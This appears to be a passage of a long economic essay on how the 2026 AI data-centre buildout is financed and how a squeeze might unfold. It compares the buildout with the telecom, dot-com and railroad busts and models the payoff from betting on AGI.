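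Yet later that month banks were preparing to lend CoreWeave several billion dollars at about 7 per cent. The rate was lower because the loan rested on Meta's credit, according to Ehsan (2026) in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*. Lenders will finance chips cheaply if a hyperscaler has promised to pay for them, but they charge more than twice as much if they have to rely on the neocloud's credit. Within a year, lenders had become more willing to rely on CoreWeave's credit and then less willing. In June, Applied Digital, which builds data centres, could still raise $1.59 billion at 7 per cent for one that CoreWeave will use, down from 10 per cent the previous November, according to Stan (2026) in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*.

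If a neocloud fails, lenders with a claim on its chips are repaid first from the proceeds of selling them. The chips will probably be worth least then, because the neocloud would be losing customers when rents were already falling. A lender whose loan is backed by a hyperscaler's contract is better protected, as long as the hyperscaler keeps paying.

Suppliers' investments in their own customers come last because suppliers tend to stop investing when the customers most need the money. Nvidia can afford stakes in neoclouds while its chips sell well. If neoclouds stopped ordering, Nvidia would lose sales and its stakes would lose value, leaving it with less cash and less reason to invest again. Telecom equipment makers found themselves in this position after 2000.

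### What shareholders did in October and November

Shareholders can also restrain spending without refusing to supply money, by selling shares in companies they think spend too much. Managers whose pay depends on the share price might then cut their plans. Alphabet's fall on 29 October looks like a strong example. Its Class A shares had their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years earlier, and AP linked the fall partly to doubts about whether its AI investments will pay off. Microsoft, which had positive free cash flow, gained about 4 per cent after its results.

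But Alphabet also missed analysts' forecasts of revenue and profit, while Microsoft beat them, so we can't tell from the two reactions alone what investors think of the spending. The worst news in Alphabet's results was about search advertising, while its cloud revenue doubled. Shareholders seem to have worried less about weak AI sales than about search advertising, which pays for the AI spending.

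The fall in Alphabet's shares also didn't change anybody's plans right away. Amazon reported its results a few hours after Alphabet's shares closed, with free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over the past year, against plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Despite Alphabet's fall, Amazon confirmed plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and meaningfully more in 2027, and its own shares dropped about 7 per cent. Companies can't rewrite a budget in a day, so the plans they announce for 2027 will be a better test of whether the fall affected spending.

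The larger falls in November are poor evidence that weak AI revenue frightens investors, because much of the news behind them was about other things. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent after Democrats won large victories in the US midterm elections, because investors feared that new governors would obstruct data-centre construction. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a Reuters account of that fall, adds that higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller AI firms to raise money. In the week to 20 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, the index fell by about 10 per cent. CadNews' *Wall Street Review* (2026) lists a change of leadership at Nvidia, tighter financial conditions and opposition to data centres among the causes. Prices partly recovered the following week.

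The falls still matter, because lenders who have become cautious over elections or interest rates will be less patient when revenue falls short of expectations.

### What S&P and the Bank of England expect

S&P expects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it counts as hyperscalers, including SpaceX and Oracle, and no recovery until 2029. It is more pessimistic about Microsoft than Epoch AI, whose trends do not show the company's free cash flow turning negative until the second half of 2028. In forecasting a recovery, S&P assumes that AI revenue accelerates in 2028 while growth in capital spending slows. If sellers capture little of AI's value, the revenue acceleration is the part of that assumption most likely to fail, and the companies would have to spend less to recover.

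The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI finance "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the system is becoming more likely to spread to others. The report estimates hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as bonds. The total therefore covers what the companies might have to pay over many years, and is much larger than their ordinary debt. The Bank says these commitments could come under strain if investors came to expect less revenue from AI.

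The Bank also reports that the autumn's falls in share prices had little effect on other markets, although hedge funds that sold assets to repay loans made some of the falls worse. But it expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027 and to raise it from more sources, including private credit and riskier corporate loans.

### Why a cut would take time to show

Hyperscalers sign contracts for chips, buildings and electricity long before they pay for them. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments equal more than four and a half years of capital spending at its 2026 rate, though they include some non-capital spending, such as energy and inventory for its chip sales. Even if Alphabet decided that AI would never be profitable, it would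 keep receiving equipment and paying for it.

Commitments on this scale delay a cut but may not prevent one. Alphabet doesn't publish a schedule of what it could cancel or postpone, and a supplier that depends on one huge customer will often agree to later deliveries to keep that customer. A supplier with other buyers waiting would hold Alphabet to its contract, but then demand for chips is strong and Alphabet has less reason to cut.

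The labs' take-or-pay contracts also help sustain investment, since Anthropic's give Google and Amazon a reason to keep building even if its sales weaken. At the end of September, Microsoft had $677 billion of signed business contracts for services it had yet to deliver, 73 per cent more than a year earlier. The value of such contracts depends on whether the customers can pay. A hyperscaler can enforce a contract against a lab with money, but if the lab runs short, the hyperscaler will probably accept less.

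Capital spending is therefore a late sign of trouble. If investors lost patience in early 2027, data-centre spending could keep rising for several quarters while companies paid for earlier orders. New leases and purchase commitments would drop first.

### A squeeze, step by step

Suppose that in 2027 several large AI sellers report disappointing revenue, and lenders decide that many data centres will not earn their cost. The cuts would probably come in this order:

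1. **Neoclouds without a hyperscaler's contract.** They have no older business to live on, and their lenders can change terms within weeks. They would cancel orders for chips they had not yet financed. CoreWeave could carry on with projects that Meta or another strong customer stands behind.
2. **Builders of data centres that have no tenant yet.** Banks and private credit funds would ask to see a signed lease from a strong company before lending, and many projects would stop at that point.
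3. **Labs that spend more than they earn.** They can't easily leave contracts they have already signed, so they would sign fewer new ones. OpenAI would have to persuade investors to cover its projected deficit at a time when those investors were losing money elsewhere.
4. **Oracle.** It spends far more than its operating cash flow and would need to borrow or sell shares at bad prices.
5. **Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.** Before cutting construction, Alphabet and Meta could stop buying back their own shares, and all three could sell more bonds. They would probably also slow new orders.
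6. **Microsoft.** It still had cash to spare in the third quarter of 2026, so lenders could force it to cut last, though its managers might choose to cut earlier.

The later steps would make the earlier ones worse. If hyperscalers signed fewer contracts, neoclouds would lose the commitments that let them borrow at 7 per cent. Nvidia would sell fewer chips and have less money to invest in neoclouds. Problems at neoclouds would also affect hyperscalers directly. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from outside suppliers and already had to lower its 2026 spending when some of them delivered late.

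Neoclouds such as CoreWeave would cut first, but they are the smallest part of the buildout. CoreWeave's planned investment for 2026 is about 5 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend. Cancelling all of it would reduce the total by less than a 10 per cent cut by those four companies. A severe squeeze on neoclouds might therefore barely reduce total spending.

Cutting hyperscalers off from all outside money would matter much more, but their spending would not necessarily fall. On Epoch AI's trends, the five companies' operating cash flow in 2027 would be about 23 per cent higher than in 2026, when it roughly covered their capital spending. If they could neither borrow nor sell shares, and also stopped dividends and buybacks, they could still spend 23 per cent more than in 2026, instead of 70 per cent more. Weak AI revenue would also slow the growth of cash flow,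 since much of it now comes from cloud services. If cash flow stopped growing, capital spending could still stay at its 2026 level. A lack of money would push it lower only if the older businesses shrank as well.

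## What the telecom and dot-com overbuilds show

American telecom carriers went through this kind of squeeze in the early 2000s. In the late 1990s they had borrowed heavily to lay enormous amounts of optical fibre. Lenders and shareholders lost confidence in 2000 and 2001, and the carriers cut their investment by about half, even though their customers were sending more data every month. Shares in internet companies crashed in the same years, which cut off funding for companies that relied on selling new shares, whereas the carriers failed mainly because they could not repay their debts.

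### Many networks on the same routes

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lifted legal barriers that had kept local telephone companies, long-distance carriers and cable companies out of one another's markets. New carriers formed, and investors competed to fund them. Capital investment by listed telecom carriers rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, about 1.2 per cent of US GDP that year.

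Much of the money went on nearly identical networks linking the same big cities. Qwest finished its network in 1999. IXC, Touch America and Williams were due to finish theirs in 2000 and Level 3 in early 2001, according to Channel Futures' *Identity Crisis*. The older carriers, AT&T, MCI WorldCom and Sprint, already had equipment running on 50 to 85 per cent of their networks, so they were likely to lay more fibre too.

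Digging accounts for most of the cost of a fibre network, so a carrier that has opened a trench lays far more fibre than it needs. The spare strands stay "dark" until somebody attaches the equipment that lights them. Andrew Odlyzko (2023), a mathematician who studied internet traffic at AT&T during the boom, recalls in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that carriers often buried four empty pipes, called conduits, and pulled fibre through only one. Even if each carrier built sensibly, eight on the same route were bound to create a glut, because any one of them could have supplied it for years.

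Each builder's plan could still look sensible on its own. Hogendorn, an economist who studied whether too many firms had entered the long-distance business, attributes the expansion to fast-growing demand and a rapidly falling cost of sending each bit, both of which were real. Odlyzko, who learned of Global Crossing's plans when lawyers consulted him after the crash, says that it built the first transatlantic cable outside the old consortia of telephone companies and assumed that demand would double every year, which was about right. Its mistake was to think that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but many obtained all three. Global Crossing also expanded into networks on land and later resorted to dubious accounting, but Odlyzko blames its failure largely on rivals who believed much wilder forecasts than its own.

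### Doubling every 100 days

Those forecasts drew on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three months. The US Commerce Department repeated it in a 1998 report. Its source, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), was a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm JD Power. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, made a similar claim in a book. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, cited it when he told financial analysts that within a few years America's fibre could not possibly meet demand.

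In *Internet growth*, a paper from the end of the boom, Odlyzko found no hard data behind the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, and plenty against it. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17-million-fold in six. The American internet's main links carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. At that rate of growth, by the end of 2000 they would have carried enough to give each of 500 million users 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had a modem that managed at most 28,000 bits per second, and they used it for less than an hour a day.

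Odlyzko estimated that internet traffic had in fact roughly doubled each year since early 1997. Most carriers kept their figures secret, so he inferred this partly from the few networks that published theirs. The claim of faster growth did have some basis, since traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Executives at UUNet, WorldCom's internet business, added to the confusion. They were mostly describing how fast the capacity of UUNet's own network was growing, as Odlyzko (2010) pointed out in *off-topic*, but listeners took the figure to mean all internet traffic.

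Builders also mistakenly applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet took up only 10 per cent of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*.

| Use of long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years, with the 1997 total as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
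| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

At those growth rates, total demand grows about fourfold by the end of 2001, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of what happened. Over the same four years, carriers increased their miles of fibre fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand raised each strand's capacity about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew around 500-fold. If internet traffic really had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even that capacity would have been too little.

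### More traffic and less income

Level 3 planned to cut prices by about half every year and expected each cut to triple the amount customers bought. That implies a price elasticity of about 1.6 and revenue that grows 50% a year.

Odlyzko's data gave little support to this hope. He followed the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, where traffic from the United States grew at a steady 88 per cent a year for almost five years. In December 1998 the operators tripled the capacity of the badly congested link, but traffic growth rose only briefly. This is evidence against "build it and they will come", which Odlyzko lists among the most destructive myths of the boom. It doesn't measure price elasticity, because universities don't pay for each bit.

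Meanwhile, bandwidth prices collapsed. In June 2001 Deseret News reported that 95 per cent of America's fibre lines were idle, and that Morgan Stanley analysts thought bandwidth prices could fall 60 per cent that year, after a similar fall in 2000. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 telephone calls had dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. If prices fall 60 per cent and traffic doubles, a carrier's income still drops by a fifth. Overall demand on long-distance networks was growing by only about 41 per cent a year, and with that growth the same price fall cuts income by 43 per cent.

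The proportion of unlit fibre exaggerates the waste, because adding spare strands to an open trench costs little. Unlit fibre still limited prices, since any owner could light another strand if prices rose, although carriers argued that only lit fibre should count as supply.

Prices could fall this far because the carriers had already spent the money to build their networks. Carrying one more call cost almost nothing, so a carrier short of cash was better off selling at almost any price than leaving a line empty. Bankruptcy did not remove the excess capacity. Under American law, a bankrupt company usually keeps operating while a court reduces its debts, and afterwards it can survive on prices that would ruin rivals that still have all their debt.

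Some estimates cited in 2002 by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, put the telecom industry's debt at nearly $1 trillion. Equipment makers had added to the danger by lending customers the money to buy their products. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young carrier. Such loans helped Lucent report sales, but when Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent lost both a customer and money it was owed.

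Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, then the largest corporate bankruptcy in US history. WorldCom had fraudulently recorded billions of dollars of operating costs as capital investment, which spread them over many years and made the company look profitable. According to Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, shareholders in the industry lost roughly $2 trillion and half a million workers lost their jobs.

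By 2003 carriers' annual capital spending was about half what it had been in 2000. More than twenty years later, American carriers were still investing less per year than at the peak, even without adjusting for inflation. A drop in customer spending did not cause this. Odlyzko found that total revenue from telecom services kept rising through the crash, and that long-distance carriers' declining income came mainly from voice calls. He describes it as a crash among suppliers. AI investment could likewise fall while total AI sales are still growing, if those sales grow too slowly to cover debt payments.

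### Who came through it

Local telephone companies survived best. Their revenue stayed stable, and mobile phone revenue boomed. They owned the wires into homes and offices, which were slow and expensive to duplicate, while a dozen carriers could move data between cities. Odlyzko predicted in *Internet growth myths*, slides from the time, that the glut would take long to absorb and that this "last mile" to the customer would matter more than the fibre. This fits Teece's idea of complementary assets, in which profits go to the owners of something scarce that customers also need once many companies can supply the new technology.

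The strongest companies then bought the weakest. Verizon, a local telephone company, took over what was left of WorldCom. Level 3 had one of the most aggressive plans of the boom, but it found new investors in 2002 and survived to buy the assets of several bankrupt rivals, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Owning customers or having cash at the worst moment helped a carrier more than owning the best network.

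### The crash in internet shares

Most dot-com companies had few assets to borrow against, so they raised money from venture capital firms and by selling shares to the public. They did not have to repay that money, but a company that spends more than it earns has to keep finding buyers for new shares, and by the end of 2000 few people wanted any. The Nasdaq, where many dot-com shares traded, fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002. Pets.com, an online pet supply shop and one of the failures mentioned in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, listed its shares in February 2000 and closed that November.

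Amazon's shares also lost more than 90 per cent of their value, but the company had raised several hundred million dollars in Europe about a month before the market peaked. That money gave it time to cut costs, and it made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001. eBay took a fee on other people's sales and held no inventory, so it was already profitable and did not need new investors. A company with a good product could still fail if it happened to need money in 2001.

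The crash in shares also hurt the telecom carriers, because internet companies had been buying their bandwidth with investors' money. AI sellers are similarly exposed to the venture-funded start-ups that buy many of their tokens. A lab that runs a deficit must persuade investors to cover it, as the dot-coms did. It has also signed take-or-pay contracts, so it owes large fixed sums regardless of its sales, like a telecom carrier.

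### How AI differs

The AI buildout is larger relative to the economy than the telecom buildout was. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) puts average annual investment at 0.8 per cent of US GDP for the telecom expansion of 1996 to 2003 and about 2.4 per cent for railways between 1865 and 1890, and projects 2.8 per cent for AI between 2025 and 2032. The projection assumes that developers build all 200 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity that announced and planned projects could add by 2032, which they probably won't. But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together already plan to spend a little over 2 per cent of US GDP in 2026, though some of that spending is abroad or unrelated to AI.

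| | Telecom, 1996 to 2003 | AI, late 2026 | What the difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8% of GDP a year | 2.8% of GDP a year, projected | A bust would do more damage |
| Who pays | Bond buyers, banks, shareholders and equipment makers, with established carriers | Mostly hyperscalers with large older businesses | Less likely |
| Share of debt | Nearly $1 trillion owed by 2002, by some estimates | About 40% of the total, but 70–80% for buildings | Less likely, except at neoclouds and project companies |
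| Evidence of growth | Rumour, mostly false | Reported sales | Less likely |
| Capacity in use | About 5% of fibre in 2001 | Nearly all | Less likely for now |
| Price trend | Bandwidth down about 60% a year | Chip rents rising, token prices falling | Less likely for now |
| Number of builders | At least eight national American networks | Five or six giants and many neoclouds | Slightly less likely |
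| Contracts | Long leases, some with customers who failed | Take-or-pay contracts, many with labs that lose money | A bust would start later, but might be worse |
| Life of the assets | Decades | Three to six years for chips | Losses would be worse, but the glut would clear sooner |

The most important difference between the AI buildout and the earlier overbuilds is who pays. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, Krugman (2026) observes that established companies are doing most of the building, though their cash flow no longer covers it. He recalls that dot-com technology turned out to be very important, but the big spenders kept little of the gain. Bernstein adds that borrowing was not yet a worry when he first wrote about an AI bubble in October 2025. Even so, a hyperscaler that stopped building would still have a profitable business, which Winstar and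 Global Crossing did not have.

Van Nieuwerburgh's account of the debt is also fairly reassuring. Hyperscalers mostly use their own money for chips, and outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply, which last much longer. If chips lost their value early, hyperscalers' shareholders would bear most of the loss. Fibre builders, by contrast, had borrowed against networks whose resale value collapsed at the same time as their income. CoreWeave and other neoclouds are the exception among AI builders, because they have borrowed against the chips themselves.

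High use of existing capacity does not rule out a coming glut. The older telecom carriers were using most of their networks in 2000, and Level 3's chief executive was predicting a shortage months before newspapers reported a glut. But he was relying on a false growth rate, while today's shortage is visible in the rents that customers pay for chips. The capacity that could produce an AI glut is still under construction or on order. Full data centres in 2026 are good evidence that demand justified the spending of 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence that it will justify the $1 trillion that four companies may spend in 2027.

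AI companies can also measure their growth, but they could still repeat the telecom mistake of extrapolating a brief spurt. At its growth rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would double about every 70 days, faster than the mythical rate for internet traffic. At its third-quarter rate, doubling would take around five and a half months. Anyone who planned data centres that summer using the second-quarter rate would have made the same mistake as people who assumed the internet's 1996 growth would last. The third-quarter rate is still extraordinary, as was the yearly doubling of internet traffic.

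Fewer companies are building for AI than in the telecom boom, and chips and grid connections are harder to get than fibre was. These limits could prevent an overbuild, but Global Crossing trusted similar barriers. A shortage of chips or power protects those who already have them only until suppliers catch up. Furman thinks that model makers have little protection, since users can easily move from Claude to ChatGPT and, as models improve, an older one is good enough for most purposes. In the telecom boom, new equipment multiplied the capacity of fibre already in the ground. Better software also increases what existing chips can do, though far more slowly than 100-fold in four years.

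The effect of the contracts is harder to judge. A telecom customer who signed for a $12 million line in 1999 was competing two years later with companies that paid $1.8 million. If chip rents collapsed, Anthropic's commitments, some of which run well into the 2030s, could likewise leave it competing with a lab that had waited and paid less. The contracts would protect the cloud providers' revenue for as long as Anthropic could pay. Odlyzko noticed in 2001 that carriers were still selling undersea capacity on 25-year contracts, even though traffic was doubling every year and a customer would need almost ten times as much capacity after three years.

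### What a bust would leave behind

Many people who expect an AI bust take some comfort from the telecom bust, arguing that investors lost their money but cheap fibre then carried streaming video and cloud computing. Dubach writes in *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026) that the network eventually ran at capacity, after a decade and several dozen bankruptcies. If 5 per cent of capacity is in use and demand grows fourfold every four years, filling the rest takes nearly nine years, which is close to Dubach's decade.

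Odlyzko doubts part of this story. His impression, from people in the industry, is that carriers never lit much of the fibre laid around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. In at least some cases, they pulled the newer fibre through the empty conduits. He would like data on this, and one carrier's records could settle how common it was. Kshirsagar believes instead that much of the 1990s fibre is still in use. On either account the trenches and permits kept their value, but the fibre itself kept much of its value only if Kshirsagar is right.

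Buildings and power connections are the AI equivalent of conduits. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure, and $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. So roughly a third of the money buys long-lived assets. A grid connection can take several years to secure, so an existing one is valuable to whoever buys the site. This fits the telecom analyst Nandlall's view, in *What will an AI crash look like?* (2026), that a crash could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply.

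The other two-thirds is why the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) warns of stranded assets. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. In a 2027 bust, he argues, a data centre full of two-year-old H100s, Nvidia chips launched in 2022, would be comparatively worthless, so new companies could not buy it cheaply and build something on it.

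He seems to understate how long chips last, since cloud providers have run older types for seven to nine years. A chip that falls in price can still do the same calculations, and the lower price would make it attractive to a university or a small lab. Its owner would also have reason to keep it running. By the estimates used earlier, $1 trillion of data centres needs about $230 billion of revenue a year to satisfy its investors but only $40 billion to cover its running costs. Rents could therefore drop by more than 80 per cent before owners switched the machines off. The price of IDT's telephone line fell by 85 per cent for much the same reason.

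Cheap computing power after a bust would probably last for years, but not for decades as the conduits did. If hyperscalers increased their purchases by 70 per cent a year, kept each server for six years and then stopped buying, most of their servers would be nearly new at that point. Measured by purchase price, they would have retired only about 17 per cent of them after three years and 57 per cent after five. Meanwhile, half-empty data centres would fill in less than two years if use grew by 50 per cent a year. The AI industry could thus start investing again much sooner than telecom carriers did, unless lenders stayed away for other reasons.

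*After the AI Crash* (Vanderbilt University, 2026) recommends that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud and fund research that companies might abandon. Reusing the buildings is more plausible than reusing the chips. If Congress took three years to agree, it would still acquire useful sites, but it would need to replace much of the equipment within a few years.

### Whether the largest companies would absorb the rest

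Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks a bust would strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warns that they could absorb their rivals, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first.

The railroad history supports him. Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts in American railroad construction between 1869 and 1896, with spending in the early 1870s reaching nearly 5 per cent of GDP. In the busts of 1873 and 1893, roughly a quarter of railroads went bankrupt, according to the investment firm Alhambra Partners. The banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised many of the failed lines, and by the early 1900s, Kshirsagar writes, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. Congress had passed a law to regulate railroads in 1887, but it had little effect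 for nearly two decades, and the industry consolidated before regulation took hold. The telecom industry also consolidated within a few years of its crash.

Kshirsagar expects consolidation in AI to do more harm than it did in those industries. Railroads charged by weight and distance, could not see which farms were most profitable, and faced legal and practical barriers to farming themselves. Hyperscalers charge by use with no limit on their rates, see which applications generate the most traffic, and already sell software that competes with their customers'. He concludes that hyperscalers might earn enough to justify the buildout, but that the public would get less of the benefit than it did from railways or fibre. On this view, a bust that began because sellers captured too little of AI's value could leave the surviving sellers capturing more of it.

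Several points weaken that conclusion. Kshirsagar treats each lab as tied to one hyperscaler, but Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He also accepts that a strong supply of open-weight models would limit what the survivors could charge. In a bust that began with weak AI revenue, most hyperscalers would be short of cash, though they could still buy a failing rival with their own shares.

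Wheeler's warning seems sound for the smaller companies. A hyperscaler would be an obvious buyer for a neocloud with good sites and too much debt, because it could refinance that debt at a much lower rate. An independent lab would be harder to absorb, since much of its value lies in staff who can leave, and competition authorities would probably examine the sale closely. But Amazon and Google together already own more than a quarter of Anthropic, and a lab that could not pay for its computing power might have few other buyers.

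Fewer owners would not necessarily invest more. The telecom companies that survived had less competition and steadier income than the builders of the 1990s, but they never returned to the spending levels of 2000. They had plenty of spare fibre, newer equipment kept raising its capacity, and no rival was forcing them to build ahead of demand.

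## Why investment might continue despite weak revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's own target.

Spending on data centres was still rising. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, out of about $730 billion planned for the year. TrendForce puts the figure for a wider group of nine companies at $957 billion, according to Telecompaper.

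The hyperscalers could keep spending at the 2026 level out of operating cash flow as long as their older businesses stay healthy. By the method used earlier, each $730 billion they spend has to bring in about $335 billion a year from final customers for six years, if data centre owners receive half of what customers pay. Managers who doubt customers will pay that much may still have reasons to build.

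### A small chance of an enormous payoff

Suppose a company can spend $500 billion on data centres that will never recover their full cost from ordinary customers. It thinks they would give it a 5 per cent chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that owning AGI would be worth $10 trillion in today's money. The expected payoff is 0.05 × $10 trillion = $500 billion, so on average the company breaks even. If ordinary sales recover $200 billion of the cost, a 3 per cent chance is enough to break even.

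Weak revenue raises the chance of success a company needs to justify the investment, but does not rule the investment out. A delayed payoff also raises the required chance. If a $10 trillion payoff arrives in ten years, it is worth about $3.9 trillion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and the company needs a 13 per cent chance of success. The company will also have had to replace its chips by then. Lenders have little reason to fund the investment, because they receive the same interest however large the payoff is, so the money has to come from shareholders or the company's older businesses.

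The example also assumes the company has no rivals. Suppose five companies each spend $500 billion and the chance of AGI arriving is still 5 per cent.

| Who gets the $10 trillion | One company's payoff if AGI arrives | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One company, with no rivals | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
| One of five rivals, each equally likely to win | A one-in-five chance of $10 trillion | $100 billion |
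| Mostly customers, because all five build AGI and compete on price | $160 billion | $8 billion |

The last row uses the 8 per cent share that chatbot sellers seem to capture, split five ways, and leaves out running costs. A company in that position would get back less than a third of what it spent, even if AGI were certain to arrive.

The bet makes sense only for a company that expects a lasting lead. Using data up to October 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that when a new release puts a lab ahead of the other leading labs, 40 to 50 per cent of its lead disappears within a year. AI that does AI research could make leads last longer. Peterson notes that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic reports that its own models write much of its code. If the leading lab's AI improved itself faster than its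 rivals' AI did, the lead would grow, and an outcome like the one in the first row of the table would become possible.

David Cahn, who asked the $600 billion question in 2024, argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) that only AGI could justify the spending that companies were proposing for the next decade. They were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres, which would cost $5 trillion to $12.5 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. If the payoff were $10 trillion and there were no other income, spending $5 trillion would need at least a 50 per cent chance of success to break even, and spending $12.5 trillion would lose money even if success were certain.

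Cahn thought that Microsoft and Amazon were mainly building for customers, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were spending as if AGI were close. He also thought the probability of AGI implied by total spending was diverging from the probability scientists would give, since spending was rising and well-known researchers were pushing back their forecasts.

Part of Cahn's argument is out of date. He wrote that progress had tapered off, but models improved quickly through 2026. When he wrote, ChatGPT was bringing in about $12 billion a year, and OpenAI's revenue is now about four times that. His worry about research holds up better. Labs hire students out of PhD programmes and reward work that produces results within one to three years, so fewer people look for a different approach. If AGI needs one, the company in the example has a smaller chance of reaching it than it thinks.

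A reader commented below Cahn's essay that AI spending could be justified without AGI. If AI agents saved 1 per cent of the world's wages and raised output by 3 per cent, the gain would be almost $4 trillion a year, which the reader thought could justify $1 trillion of annual spending. But AI sellers would receive only part of that gain. At 8 per cent, they would receive about $310 billion a year, less than the $335 billion that a single year's spending at the 2026 level requires. At 25 per cent, they would receive nearly $1 trillion, enough to support almost three years' spending.

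If ordinary sales repaid nothing, each year of spending at the 2026 level would have to raise the chance of winning the $10 trillion by 7.3 percentage points. Over three years, that adds up to 22 points, which few shareholders would believe. If sales repaid 80 per cent, 1.5 points a year would be enough. Hope of AGI could therefore make up for mediocre sales for many years, but it could probably replace sales entirely for only two or three. A series of disappointing models would end investors' hope of a large payoff. So would several labs reaching AGI at about the same time, because customers would then get most of the payoff.

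### Taking customers from rivals

A lab can also profit at its competitors' expense, even when its customers keep most of the value of a better model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu work out when taking profit from rivals leads to too much investment. Suppose a better model would add $100 million to a lab's profit. Of that, $48 million would come from customers who leave rival labs, which would lose the same amount. Users would gain $65 million beyond what they pay. The total gain to labs and users would be 100 − 48 + 65 = $117 million.

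The lab ignores both its rivals' losses and its users' gains. It will pay up to $100 million for an improvement that is worth $117 million to society, so it invests too little. It would invest too much only if it took more profit from rivals, which economists call business stealing, than it left in surplus for users.

The amounts in the example match what Zhang, Zhang and Xu find for AI models. They estimated demand from weekly sales on the OpenRouter marketplace. In their model, if labs set the prices that earn them the most,

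profit taken from rivals ÷ surplus left with users = (1 − *s*₀ − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the lab's own share of use, and *s*₀ is the share that goes to free models and other products that earn the leading labs nothing. With *s* = 0.27 and *s*₀ = 0.19, the ratio is 0.54 ÷ 0.73, or 0.74. It is below 1 because a customer who switches from a free model gains from the improvement, but no rival loses profit.

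The ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89 under other plausible estimates of profit margins and of how buyers respond to price. The formula also holds rivals' investment fixed, although a simulation in which labs respond to one another gave a result in the same direction. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, so rivalry probably has more effect there than among companies with long contracts.

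Investment that is too low for society can still be too high for the labs. Suppose the improvement costs $90 million, leaving a lab with an expected profit of $10 million, and three similar labs all invest. The customers they take from one another cancel out, so each gains only 100 − 48 = $52 million and loses $38 million overall. But a lab that held back while the other two invested would lose $48 million, so all three keep spending even though they lose money.

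Labs that fall behind lose customers quickly. After about a month of adoption, a typical frontier model loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks and 96 per cent within a year, mostly to newer models from other labs. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that a lab that stopped releasing models would lose about 87 per cent of its market share in a year. If every closed lab stopped at once, each would still lose about 41 per cent a year to open-weight models and other alternatives, so an agreement to stop would only partly protect them.

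Weak revenue makes this race harder to afford. At a 60 per cent gross margin, a model can repay its development cost if its annual sales rate about a month after launch is 1.4 times that cost and the market grows as fast as OpenRouter's has. If the market doesn't grow, the sales rate must be 4.2 times the cost. Not every model has to pay for itself, because labs reuse much of the research in later models, but a flat market would lengthen the wait for a return.

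In the autumn, investors were still funding frontier AI, but on better terms for the lab that seemed to be winning. OpenAI's customers spent less on its new model, GPT-6.2, than the company had expected, and competition from Anthropic added to the pressure, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering both figures. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by listing its shares.

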